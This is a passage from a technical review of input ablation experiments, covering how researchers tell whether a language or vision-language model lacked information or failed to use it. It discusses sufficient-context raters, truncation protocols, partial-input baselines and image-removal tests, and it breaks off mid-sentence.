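# Testing whether a neural model lacks information or fails to use it: the design and reading of input ablation experiments

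## What it means for a model to have information and to use it

Input ablation is a method for finding out what a neural model does with its input. An experimenter removes or replaces part of the input and measures how the output changes. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used the word "ablation" in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, by analogy with biology, where it means removing part of an organism. Researchers now use the term for disabling a model's internal parts as well as for removing or replacing its input.

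The method is most useful when a model gets something wrong. Suppose a user gives a vision-language model (one that takes images and text together) a photograph of a blue banana and asks what colour the banana is, and the model answers "yellow". The blue may have been missing from the model's input, for example because an app had converted the photograph to black and white. Or the blue may have been in the input but did not affect the answer, because bananas are nearly always yellow in the model's training data.

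Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, use the same banana to ask whether the model failed to capture the visible colour internally, or whether the learned association with yellow overrode an internal signal for blue. Their tests on ten models favour the second explanation. In text tasks, too, accuracy alone does not show whether a model used the information it was given. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, points out that a model can answer wrongly with every required passage in the prompt, and can answer correctly from what it memorised in training without using the passages.

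### Four kinds of failure

Two explanations turn out to be too few. A wrong answer can arise in at least four ways:

1. The input lacks the fact. The photograph is black and white, or a search step fetched the wrong document.
2. The input contains the fact, but the model's internal states (the arrays of numbers it computes on the way to an answer) do not encode it in a form that later steps can read.
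3. The internal states encode the fact, but it moves the answer too little, or not at all.
4. The fact carries proper weight, and the model reasons with it wrongly.

Faulty reasoning is easy to mistake for ignorance. *Composition Collapse* (2026) examines questions that require combining several facts, each of which the model gets right on its own. In a checked sample of 251 apparent failures, 70 were faults of format or marking, which an experimenter should rule out before diagnosing anything. The other 181 were genuine failures to combine the facts, and in 88 of these the model put dates in the wrong order or confused the boundaries of an interval. Supplying the dates again would not obviously help.

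The boundaries between kinds of error depend on the test. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) sorts the errors of vision-language models by whether the answer lies in the direction the model already leans (some lean towards "yes", others towards "no") and whether a middle layer encodes the correct answer. Any error in the leaning direction counts as "prior override", regardless of what the middle layer encodes. That class therefore includes both errors where the model never encoded the correct answer and errors where it did but still answered in the direction it leans. The remaining errors count as "encoded but disconnected" if the middle layer encodes the correct answer and as "perception failure" if it does not. Xia uses finer categories for models that read documents. Such a model can miss the evidence, pick up only part of it, pick up a distractor, combine passages incompletely, or find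 the right passage and still give the wrong form of answer.

In this report, an *ablation* is an experiment that removes or disables part of a model's input or internals and measures what changes. *Availability* means that the information needed for the right answer is present in the model's input or, where stated, in its internal states. *Use* means that the output depends on the information, so changing the information changes the output. *Weight* is how strongly a piece of information moves the output, relative to the model's prior leaning and its other inputs.

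Philosophers similarly distinguish between carrying information and using it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for deciding whether part of a language model represents something. One of them, the Use Criterion, requires that the system use the information in its activations to perform the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes the concept less general. Tying it to a task seems right for diagnosing errors, though, because a model might use a banana's colour when describing the picture but ignore it when judging whether the fruit is ripe.

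### Available information and used information

Information theory puts these ideas on a scale. It starts with entropy, the average uncertainty about an unknown Y before anyone looks at any evidence:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Four equally likely colours give an entropy of 2 bits. The *mutual information* between X and Y is the amount by which learning X reduces that uncertainty, on average:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

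Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. If a blurred photograph always narrows four colours down to two, it carries one bit of information and leaves one bit of uncertainty. If X and Y are unrelated, their mutual information is zero. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed mutual information as the natural measure of how much a model's internal representations hold about a property of a sentence.

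Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, apply it to the whole path from a fact to an answer:

V → W → H → Y

V is the true value, W the prompt, H the model's internal state when it must answer, and Y the answer. (H followed by brackets denotes entropy instead.) They call I(V;H) the *available information* and I(V;Y) the *used information*. "Available" here means available inside the model, one step after the prompt.

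Used information cannot exceed available information, because the model computes Y from H. Whatever the answer reveals about the truth must have come through the internal state. To prove it, write the information that H and Y jointly hold about V in two ways:

I(V;H,Y) = I(V;H) + I(V;Y|H) = I(V;Y) + I(V;H|Y)

Given H, the answer Y adds no information about V, so I(V;Y|H) = 0. Since I(V;H|Y) cannot be negative, I(V;H) ≥ I(V;Y). This is the data-processing inequality. It still holds when the answer is chosen partly at random, as long as the randomness is unrelated to V. It also applies to the earlier arrow, from prompt to internal state, so the internal state cannot contain more information about the truth than the prompt does.

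Used information differs from accuracy, and it can be high even when a model is always wrong. Suppose there are four equally common colours and a model always names the one after the true colour on a fixed list. Every answer is wrong, but anyone who knew the rule could work out the true colour from the answer, so I(V;Y) is the full 2 bits. A model that is also always wrong but spreads its errors evenly over the three other colours conveys only about 0.42 bits. Karim and colleagues prove more generally that, at a given error rate, used information is lowest when the errors have no pattern, and that systematic errors raise it.

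The other mistake is to take I(V;Y) as proof that the model used a particular input. Over a set of ordinary fruit photographs, a model could ignore every image and rely on the words of the question, answering "yellow" for bananas and "red" for strawberries, and still show high mutual information between the correct answer and its own. Use, as defined above, concerns what happens when someone changes the information, so a well-designed ablation can establish it but a correlation across examples cannot.

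### Present but unusable

On the chain above, "not encoded" ought to mean that I(V;H) is small, but for models that read text this is almost never literally true. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard decoder-only language models, which process text from left to right and predict what comes next, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last position. This holds at the start of training and after any finite number of training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. If every prompt produces a different state, the state determines the prompt, so strictly speaking no information about the prompt is lost.

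Rounding the model's numbers to a coarser scale, known as quantization, can give two different prompts the same internal states. The theorem also covers only sequences drawn from a finite vocabulary, so it does not apply to a photograph that software has shrunk before it enters the model. But for text, the internal states contain the facts in roughly the way an intercepted cipher contains a battle plan. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that each set of states has one correct source text and that the problem is computing it efficiently. The recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the states at every position in the text, and they leave an efficient method for the last state alone to future work.

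So a useful notion of information has to mention who is reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. Choose a limited class of predictive models, F. Find the member of F that predicts Y best without X, and the member that predicts Y best with X. *Usable information* is the fall in the best achievable loss:

I_F(X→Y) = min E[−log f(Y)] − min E[−log f(Y|X)]

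Both minima are taken over the models f in F. The loss −log f is small when the model gave high probability to what happened. Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if F contains every possible predictor, but with a narrower F it can be zero even when mutual information is high.

In an invented example, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. The two switches together determine the answer, so they carry one bit of information about it. If F contains only models that give each switch a score and add the scores, the best of them can do no better than a fifty-fifty guess, so the usable information is zero. If the same class of models instead receives as input whether the switches differ, the usable information rises to one bit. Computation can never increase mutual information, but it can create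 usable information, as decrypting a message does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about internal states, which may hold a lot of total information about a fact but very little usable information if they encode it in a highly nonlinear form.

*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) gives an example closer to everyday language models. A prompt contains a user's scrambled ("hashed") password, and the model is asked to continue with the real one. The scrambled version in principle narrows the possibilities to a handful, but no known efficient predictor gains anything from it.

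The claim that a model has not encoded a fact, then, should be read as saying that a probe of limited power cannot extract the fact from the internal states. The experimenter chooses that limit, and a different choice can change whether an error counts as missing information or as a failure to use it. Usable information also describes the best model in a class, which may not be the model being tested. Retraining within the class will not help if no member can extract the fact. If some member can but the tested model does not, the failure comes from what the tested model learned.

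### No use and underuse

A model can use information to a greater or lesser degree, and log-odds are a convenient unit for measuring how much. An answer with probability p has log-odds log(p/(1−p)), where log is the natural logarithm. Log-odds of zero mean the answer has a 50% chance of being right, and positive log-odds mean the chance is higher. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing the evidence are the prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence.

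In an example with made-up numbers, a model rates the correct answer as unlikely before reading a document, with log-odds of −2. The document contains evidence worth +3 in log-odds for that answer. If the model gives this evidence weight w, its final log-odds are −2 + 3w.

| Weight on the evidence | Log-odds | Probability of the correct answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full) | +1 | 0.73 | right |
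| 0.5 (half) | −0.5 | 0.38 | wrong |
| 0 (none) | −2 | 0.12 | wrong |

At half weight the model answers wrongly, although the document raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.12 to 0.38. The model answers correctly only when the weight passes two thirds. An experimenter who deletes the document and looks only at the final answer will find it wrong both before and after, and may conclude that the model ignored the document. Comparing the probabilities would show that the model used it. Zero weight is *no use*, and a weight between zero and one is *underuse*.

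The example stipulates that the document is worth +3, but with real evidence somebody has to establish that value. A document worth only +1.5, taken at full weight, also gives 0.38, and then the model has made no mistake in weighing it. So whether a model underuses evidence always depends on a standard for how much that evidence should count.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, fit a sum of this form to real models, but put the multiplier on the prior; a Bayesian reasoner's would be one, and all those they measured were lower. Weight can be too small on either side. (The word also has another sense: for Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, the weight of a belief is the number of new observations it is worth.)

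### Why the diagnosis matters

A model that lacks information needs a better input, such as a colour photograph, better search results or one more document, but more input of the same sort may not help a model that underuses what it has. Karim and colleagues argue that when a prompt already contains the answer, neither retrieval nor a larger model is enough on its own, because the evidence still has to affect the output.

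Sometimes changing the presentation is enough. In one of their tasks, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had to report a value given 1,024 filler tokens earlier (a token is a word or part of one). It got 0 of 400 cases right, but 399 when the prompt repeated the value every 128 tokens. They describe the repetition as raising available information. That description is hard to square with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, since the prompt held the value all along. It is probably better to say that repetition made the value easier to use. The other approach is to change the model, which has so far been harder. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues adjusted internal states to favour what the image showed, and gained at most 3.8%, with losses in some set-ups.

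Real collections of errors include both missing information and failure to use it. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tests AI agents that search 800 PDF documents to answer questions, and breaks down 3,273 wrong answers from 17 systems. In 35.7% of them the agent had not found the right document, and in 23.0% it had the right document but the wrong page. In 28.8% it had at least one right page and still answered wrongly, and in 12.6% it gave no answer. Better search might fix many of the errors where the agent never found the right page. It would help the strongest systems much less, because most of their errors came when they had a right page, while the weakest systems mostly failed to give an answer. But the breakdown relies on the pages each agent cited. A page that an agent opened but neither used nor cited counts as one it never found, so some of the errors counted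 as search failures are probably failures to use information.

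## Check that the input contains what the answer needs

Before claiming that a model underused a fact, we need to know that the fact was in its input. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it was missing. The system used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches pieces of documents and a language model answers from them. A user asked what platform the company Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019, and the system replied that the platform was not specified. The search had found the right document, but the software that cuts documents into pieces had split off the sentence about an online booking platform, so the model answered properly given the text it received.

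Leung and colleagues traced 377 wrong answers by hand to the earliest faulty stage of their system. They also tried an automatic method, which classifies an error as the language model's fault whenever a large enough share of the relevant pieces reached the model. It classified 122 of the errors this way, but the annotators traced 60 of those, almost half, to an earlier stage. Some of the 60 may also have had a later fault, because the annotators recorded only the first. Even so, the automatic method gave weak grounds for blaming the model in those 60 cases.

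### Ways to establish availability

The safest way to ensure that the input contains what the answer needs is to build it around a known fact. The benchmark BABILong hides simple statements about people, objects and rooms in passages from old books, so a program can confirm that every statement is still in the prompt. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses documents about an invented world, which a model cannot remember from training. Its faithfulness score covers errors made when the model had sufficient information, but leaves out questions that need totals across documents, because a wrong total may come from bad arithmetic as easily as from misreading. Results on synthetic text may not carry over to contracts or medical notes.

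For real documents, human annotators can mark the passages that contain the answer. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, used such annotations to test a fact-checking system built on a small language model. They tracked the marked evidence from the document store into the bundle of at most eight passages that the model read. Checking the store alone would not have been enough, because a later search can push an earlier passage out of the bundle. In a condition with small stores, the system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and for 33 of them the complete evidence was in the bundle. The model abstained on 15 of those 33 claims. On the other 18, it reached a verdict that the system's validation rules overturned.

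Annotations are better at showing that a fact is present than that it is absent. If the marked passages are missing from the input, some unmarked passage may still contain the fact.

A person can also try to answer from the input alone. The person should receive exactly what the model received, after any cropping, shortening or conversion, and should not know the expected answer, because a vague passage looks clear to someone who knows what it is supposed to mean. People also fill gaps from their own knowledge without noticing. This check is slow, so researchers who need thousands of judgements tend to ask a language model whether the input is enough to answer from.

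### The sufficient-context study

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made this approach well known. It investigates whether RAG errors come from missing evidence or from failure to use it. The paper defines a question and its context (the retrieved text) as having *sufficient context* if and only if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in the context.

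By this definition, a text can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is wrong. For example, a text that gives the wrong birthplace for someone is sufficient for the question of where that person was born, because it supports a definite answer. This makes sufficiency weaker than availability, but it also means that the label can be assigned when nobody knows the correct answer.

They built an automatic rater by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. They instructed the model to list the questions that someone would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, answer them step by step, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. In the worked example, the question is when the publisher of a railway safety booklet ceased to exist. The publisher's name appears in one part of the text and its years of operation, 1963 to 2001, appear in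 another, so the label is 1.

To check the rater, people labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts without using reference answers or model responses. The rater agreed with them on 93.0% of the pairs, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Agreement fell to 87.0% without the worked example. Searching the context for the reference answer matched the human labels on 80.9% of the pairs.

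Joren and colleagues then split questions by sufficiency and sorted each model's responses into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. For the 115 pairs they could use the human labels, so the rater's mistakes do not affect these percentages:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
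|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

The larger models mostly answered correctly when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, they abstained about half the time or somewhat more, and often gave a wrong answer instead. The gap between larger and smaller models was much wider on Musique, a benchmark whose questions require combining two to four facts. On the Musique questions where the rater found the context sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each answered 83.4% correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74.0%, but Gemma 2 27B only 23.3%. Better search would not have fixed most of Gemma's errors on those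 questions, because the context was already sufficient.

Wrong answers in the "sufficient" columns can have causes other than underuse. Joren and colleagues examined such errors on the benchmarks and found that in some, the source text contradicted the reference answer, so a model that followed the text would be marked wrong. In others, the model had failed to combine the facts properly. They could not determine the cause of a substantial number.

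Correct answers without sufficient context are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o correctly answered 61.4% of the Musique questions whose context the rater labelled insufficient, compared with 23.1% of the insufficient pairs in the table. Joren and colleagues think memory from training explains most such successes, and they also list lucky guesses and rater errors. Rater errors may matter more than they suggest, because the rater labelled 55.4% of the Musique sample insufficient even though the sample came from the part of the benchmark meant to be answerable from the supplied passages.

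All these models came out between May and August 2024 and are several generations old. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent repetition. It gave 39 open-weight models each question twice, once with sufficient context and once with the key information removed or blurred. For 35 of the 39, answering without enough evidence was the more common error. On questions that combine several facts, Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning mode on was right 86.1% of the time with sufficient context, but abstained only 20.9% of the time without it. With reasoning off, the figures were 83.9% and 58.7%. With sufficient context, small models again did worse. Llama-3.2-3B got 45.9% of these questions right and abstained on 23.9%.

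So the main pattern from 2024 persists, at least in open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues did not test current closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), which covers 35 open-weight models, similarly reports that models good at finding information in documents may still fabricate answers at high rates.

Zhang and colleagues also show that removing evidence needs checking as much as supplying it does. They used a language model to rewrite some of the contexts, and two postgraduate students then checked the results. The students kept 762 of 1,000 single-fact examples and 791 of 1,000 counterfactual ones.

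### Removing the evidence by accident

An experiment designed to test something else can remove the evidence a model needs without anyone noticing. For example, if a researcher shortens some inputs and compares scores to see whether models do better with less text, the cuts may remove the answer along with the irrelevant material.

In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) ran this test in two ways on the same examples. The "naive" protocol keeps the beginning and end of the input and deletes the middle, whatever it contains. The "distractor-aware" protocol first identifies the content that determines the answer and deletes only from the rest. Arjmandi checked that content against each dataset's correct answers, without using the tested models. For GraphWalks, a benchmark about following links in a network, a program recomputed the correct answer from the shortened input for all 550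 examples.

The two protocols gave opposite results for the smaller models. These are the mean scores on BABILong with the full input and with a nominal 25% of it (each protocol had its own full-input run):

| Model | Full input, both runs | Middle deleted | Only distractors deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196, 0.196 | 0.058 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.333, 0.325 | 0.158 | 0.429 |
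| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.717, 0.725 | 0.283 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.921, 0.933 | 0.308 | 0.950 |

When only distractors were deleted, Haiku and Sonnet improved significantly, and Opus and GPT-5.5 hardly changed. When the middle of the input was deleted, every model did worse, and the best model's score fell most. The scores fell because this deletion left all the planted statements in place in only 0.8% of the examples. On GraphWalks, the answer could still be worked out in 26% of the examples. A researcher with only the "middle deleted" column would wrongly conclude that the models did worse because the inputs were shorter.

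The 0.8% figure somewhat overstates the damage, because an example counts as damaged if it lost any planted statement, including ones the question did not need. GPT-5.5 still scored 0.308, well above the one in six expected from guessing among the six rooms. The two protocols also sometimes produced inputs of different lengths, because a quarter of the BABILong examples contained no filler for the distractor-aware protocol to delete.

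Arjmandi argues that the results for Opus and GPT-5.5 were flat because both were already at their ceiling. This is convincing for GPT-5.5, which had little room to improve on 0.92, but less so for Opus at 0.72. On one of the harder tasks with 32,000-token inputs, Opus scored 0.40 with everything present and 0.35 with most of the filler removed. Opus had plenty of room to improve on that task, so distracting text was probably not the main obstacle.

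A careful definition of the relevant content can still miss some of it. On MRCR v2, where a model must reproduce one earlier reply from a long conversation, Sonnet's score fell by 0.655 when the middle of the conversation was deleted. It still fell by 0.112 when the target reply and the request before it were kept. Arjmandi attributes the remaining drop to missing context from other turns, which the definition had left out.

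### When sufficiency is a matter of judgement

Most texts leave something for the reader to supply. Joren and colleagues treat "Ali lives in Paris" as insufficient for naming Ali's country, since there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, they treat it as sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France. That inference requires some knowledge of geography. Yet they list another text as insufficient because the reader must infer that the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. It is hard to see a principled difference between the two inferences.

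Jain and Garimella (2025) argue in *Knowing What's Missing* that sufficiency lies on a spectrum from reasonable inference to literal statement. In one example, the question is what teachers are at high risk of. The benchmark's makers had deleted the sentence about burnout and labelled the text insufficient, but the remaining text still named occupational stress as a hazard. Jain and Garimella's rater, which allowed reasonable inferences, labelled it sufficient. When they told the rater to accept only explicit statements, its accuracy on that benchmark rose from 57.6% to 90.2% on the same documents. An experimenter should therefore decide beforehand what a reader may be assumed to know, or put the background facts in the input. Otherwise a model that lacks a background fact will seem to have underused the evidence.

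Ambiguous questions can also make a model seem to have failed to use its input. If a text says that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball, Joren and colleagues count it as sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?", because it answers the question on either reading. But a grader who expects "basketball" will mark "volleyball" wrong, although the model read the text correctly. When diagnosing underuse, it is better to rewrite or drop such questions.

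Sometimes the evidence covers only part of a question. A yes-or-no label counts it as insufficient, which hides any failure to use the part that was there. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked questions with three parts, supplied material for one, two or all of them, and had a language model judge each part separately. When told to answer only from the material, Llama 3.1 8B withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material covered. A single label per question would have put many of those failures in the "insufficient" group.

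The hardest problem to detect is a rater that misses the same evidence as the tested model. Suppose both overlook a fact in a footnote. The rater labels the input insufficient, so the test records the model's failure to use the fact as missing information. The questions left in the "sufficient" group then have easily spotted evidence, and the test underestimates how often the model fails to use information it has. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro both as the rater and as a tested model. Gemini did no better than GPT-4o on the benchmark questions it had labelled sufficient, so there is no sign that its labels favoured its own results, but two large models could easily miss the same evidence.

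Results on other datasets also suggest that the 93% agreement does not transfer well. Jain and Garimella used the same rating method with GPT-4o, and its accuracy ranged from about 59% to 88%. It was 64.9% on a dataset that combined the answerable part of Musique with added examples whose supporting passages had been removed. They also found that a model asked repeatedly what was missing from the same text could contradict itself. In one run, the model judged a passage about Metallica's 2004 earnings enough to say what the band made from its tour that year, and in another it judged the same passage insufficient.

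Changing the judge can change the result too. In Mohammadi's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 10 percentage points higher than Llama when Haiku was the judge, but the difference disappeared when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge. The judges were marking answers, which also required assessing what the text supported. A second rater from a different model family is a sensible precaution, as is a hand check that includes inputs the first rater rated insufficient, since those inputs would contain any evidence it overlooked.

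## Check whether the answer can be reached without the input

A model can also answer correctly without using its input, because it memorized the answer during training or infers it from the wording of the question. To measure how often this happens, researchers remove the input and count the answers that are still correct.

### Baselines trained on part of the input

This check became well known in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets. On six of them, the classifier did significantly better than always giving the most common label, even though the label describes how the two sentences relate. On the largest,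 the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), its accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label and 89.3% for the best model that read both sentences.

SNLI's makers had shown crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Workers who follow such instructions may use certain words whenever they want a contradiction. Poliak and colleagues looked for these "give-away" words with a simple ratio:

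p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

This is the share of hypotheses containing the word w that have the label l. If "asleep" appeared in 100 hypotheses and 80 of them were contradictions, a classifier could predict contradiction whenever it saw the word. Some successes of this kind don't come from a quirk of the dataset. One of the hypotheses is that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and a model may label it correctly from general knowledge, without any premise.

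Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe how to build and test a *partial-input baseline*. The experimenter chooses a part of the input, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the cut-down training set, and tests it on the cut-down test set. Researchers still train these baselines, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

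A partial-input baseline is trained on examples with part of the input removed, and it measures the clues in a dataset. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), its success means that the hypotheses in the training data contain predictive information about the labels. Testing an ordinary model with an input withheld measures how well that particular model can guess. Because it wasn't trained on such examples, its score depends on its existing knowledge, whether it has picked up the dataset's clues, and whether it guesses at all. The same dataset can therefore give a high score on one test and a low score on the other.

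### Frontier models without the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, used both tests on questions about images. They first sent models 200 questions, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, without including an image or saying that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. On average, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did neither in more than 60% of their replies. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan, though it had received neither image. Asadi and colleagues call these invented images "mirages".

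A model can give a confident description and still answer incorrectly, so they also measured accuracy. They ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models' accuracy without the images was 70–80% of their accuracy with them.

This ratio exaggerates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that guesses at random without the image and scores 70% with it keeps 71% of its accuracy while knowing nothing. It is better to subtract the chance rate c from both scores:

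(accuracy without − c) / (accuracy with − c)

On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them. The score without images is 67% of the score with them, or 52% after correcting both for guessing, which is still high. Asadi and colleagues also state that for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the amount the images added, but some of their own figures contradict this. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points.

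They also trained a partial-input baseline. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. So the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options contains many clues to the answers. The result doesn't show that the radiologists are bad at reading X-rays, since they hadn't practiced on 100,000 questions from the same source.

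To repair a benchmark, Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. Lucky guesses could account for much of that. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. Every model answered the remaining questions incorrectly without the images, so a model that repeats those answers when it has the images will score zero. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on what remained of MicroVQA, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that scores on the reduced benchmarks are useful only for comparing the models used to choose the deleted questions.

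### Why the results differ between benchmarks

Other image-removal tests have given very different numbers. In *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, on questions about video frames from gallbladder operations. When they removed the frames at test time, accuracy fell only from 79.4% to 72.6% on questions about what an instrument was doing, and from 52.6% to 47.8% on questions about what it was acting on.

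Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, got nearly the opposite result. They took 540 images and their questions from 21 public benchmarks, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each image. The new questions differ in how much they borrow from the original wording, and one of the four is based on the image alone. Six open-weight models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the image. Without it, they correctly answered 5–9% of the original questions and roughly 1–9% of the new ones. Singla and colleagues did not run this test on closed models, partly because of the cost.

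The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. A typical question in *SurgCheck* is "What action is the bipolar performing?", and surgeons use bipolar forceps mainly to seal tissue. Shin and colleagues also wrote versions that point to the instrument without naming it, for example with a red box around it. Even with the frame, the model scored only 29.7% on actions and 36.9% on targets with these versions. Some of that drop may come from unfamiliar phrasing, because the model had trained only on the original questions. Questions about where one anatomical structure lies relative to another give fewer clues to the answer. The model scored 11.1 on these from the text alone, and 20.3 with the frame and the rephrased question.

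Some benchmark makers screen for questions that can be answered without the input. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) used human checkers because some questions written by a language model gave away the answer, such as one that asked for the colour of "the green tiger". But filtering with a model catches only the questions that model can guess. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, excludes those that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 still answered 47.9% of the remaining questions correctly without images. It may have memorised some of them. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, and they suspect that test questions had leaked into its training data.

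The answer format matters as well. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, built a benchmark about Polish culture and language with three formats, so the same models can be compared across them. They had already rewritten or removed questions that models could answer from the text alone. These are the percentages correct with and without the image:

| Model | Yes/no: with, without | Multiple choice: with, without | Open answer: with, without |
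|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (reasoning mode) | 83.9, 54.2 | 65.9, 29.1 | 64.5, 12.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.7, 52.2 | 62.5, 24.0 | 56.6, 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.5, 48.3 | 61.3, 4.4 | 54.9, 1.0 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Without the image, accuracy is highest on yes/no questions, but it is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Kołos and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question several times with the options in rotated order, and counted it as correct only if the model chose the right option every time. Random guessing almost never meets this standard. But a model that arbitrarily picks one option and sticks to it in every order would be right about a quarter of the time, because the questions have about four options on average. GPT-5.4's 24.0% is therefore weak evidence that the text contains clues, even though it is 60 times the random baseline.

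Kołos and colleagues also tested models with the image and answer options but without the question. Qwen3.5-397B still got 56.0% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 65.9% with the question. It could often pick the option that fitted the image without seeing the question. Removing only the image would not reveal this shortcut.

### Success without the input does not show that the model ignores it

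An input can change a model's probabilities without changing its answer, as the half-weighted document did in the first section. For example, a photograph of an ordinary banana may raise the probability of "yellow" from 0.7 to 0.99, but the model will answer "yellow" with or without the photograph. When the same information reaches a model by more than one route (*redundancy*), removing an input may leave the answer unchanged even though the model uses that input.

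Average scores also hide changes in individual answers. The difference between two accuracies is the share of questions the model gets right only with the input, minus the share it gets right only without it. In the *SurgCheck* test, the difference on actions was 79.4 − 72.6 = 6.8 points. The image could have corrected the answers to 6.8% of questions with none made wrong, or corrected 27.4% and made 20.6% wrong. An experimenter should therefore report how many answers changed in each direction. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which examines models that judge where a process went wrong, recommends reporting losses as well as gains for a similar reason.

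The same paper points out that a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists but does not show that models use it. A classifier trained on hypotheses alone has to rely on whatever clues they contain, because it has nothing else. A model trained on both sentences has a choice. Srikanth and Rudinger tested what such models do in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took examples that a partial-input baseline labelled correctly and edited the context so that the right label changed. Models trained on the full input still made use of the context, even against strong clues in the hypothesis. (Replacing information in this way is a stronger test than removing it, and a later section covers it.)

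Even comparing the two runs question by question does not settle what happened in a single case. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, used such a comparison to label the responses that models gave with the image present:

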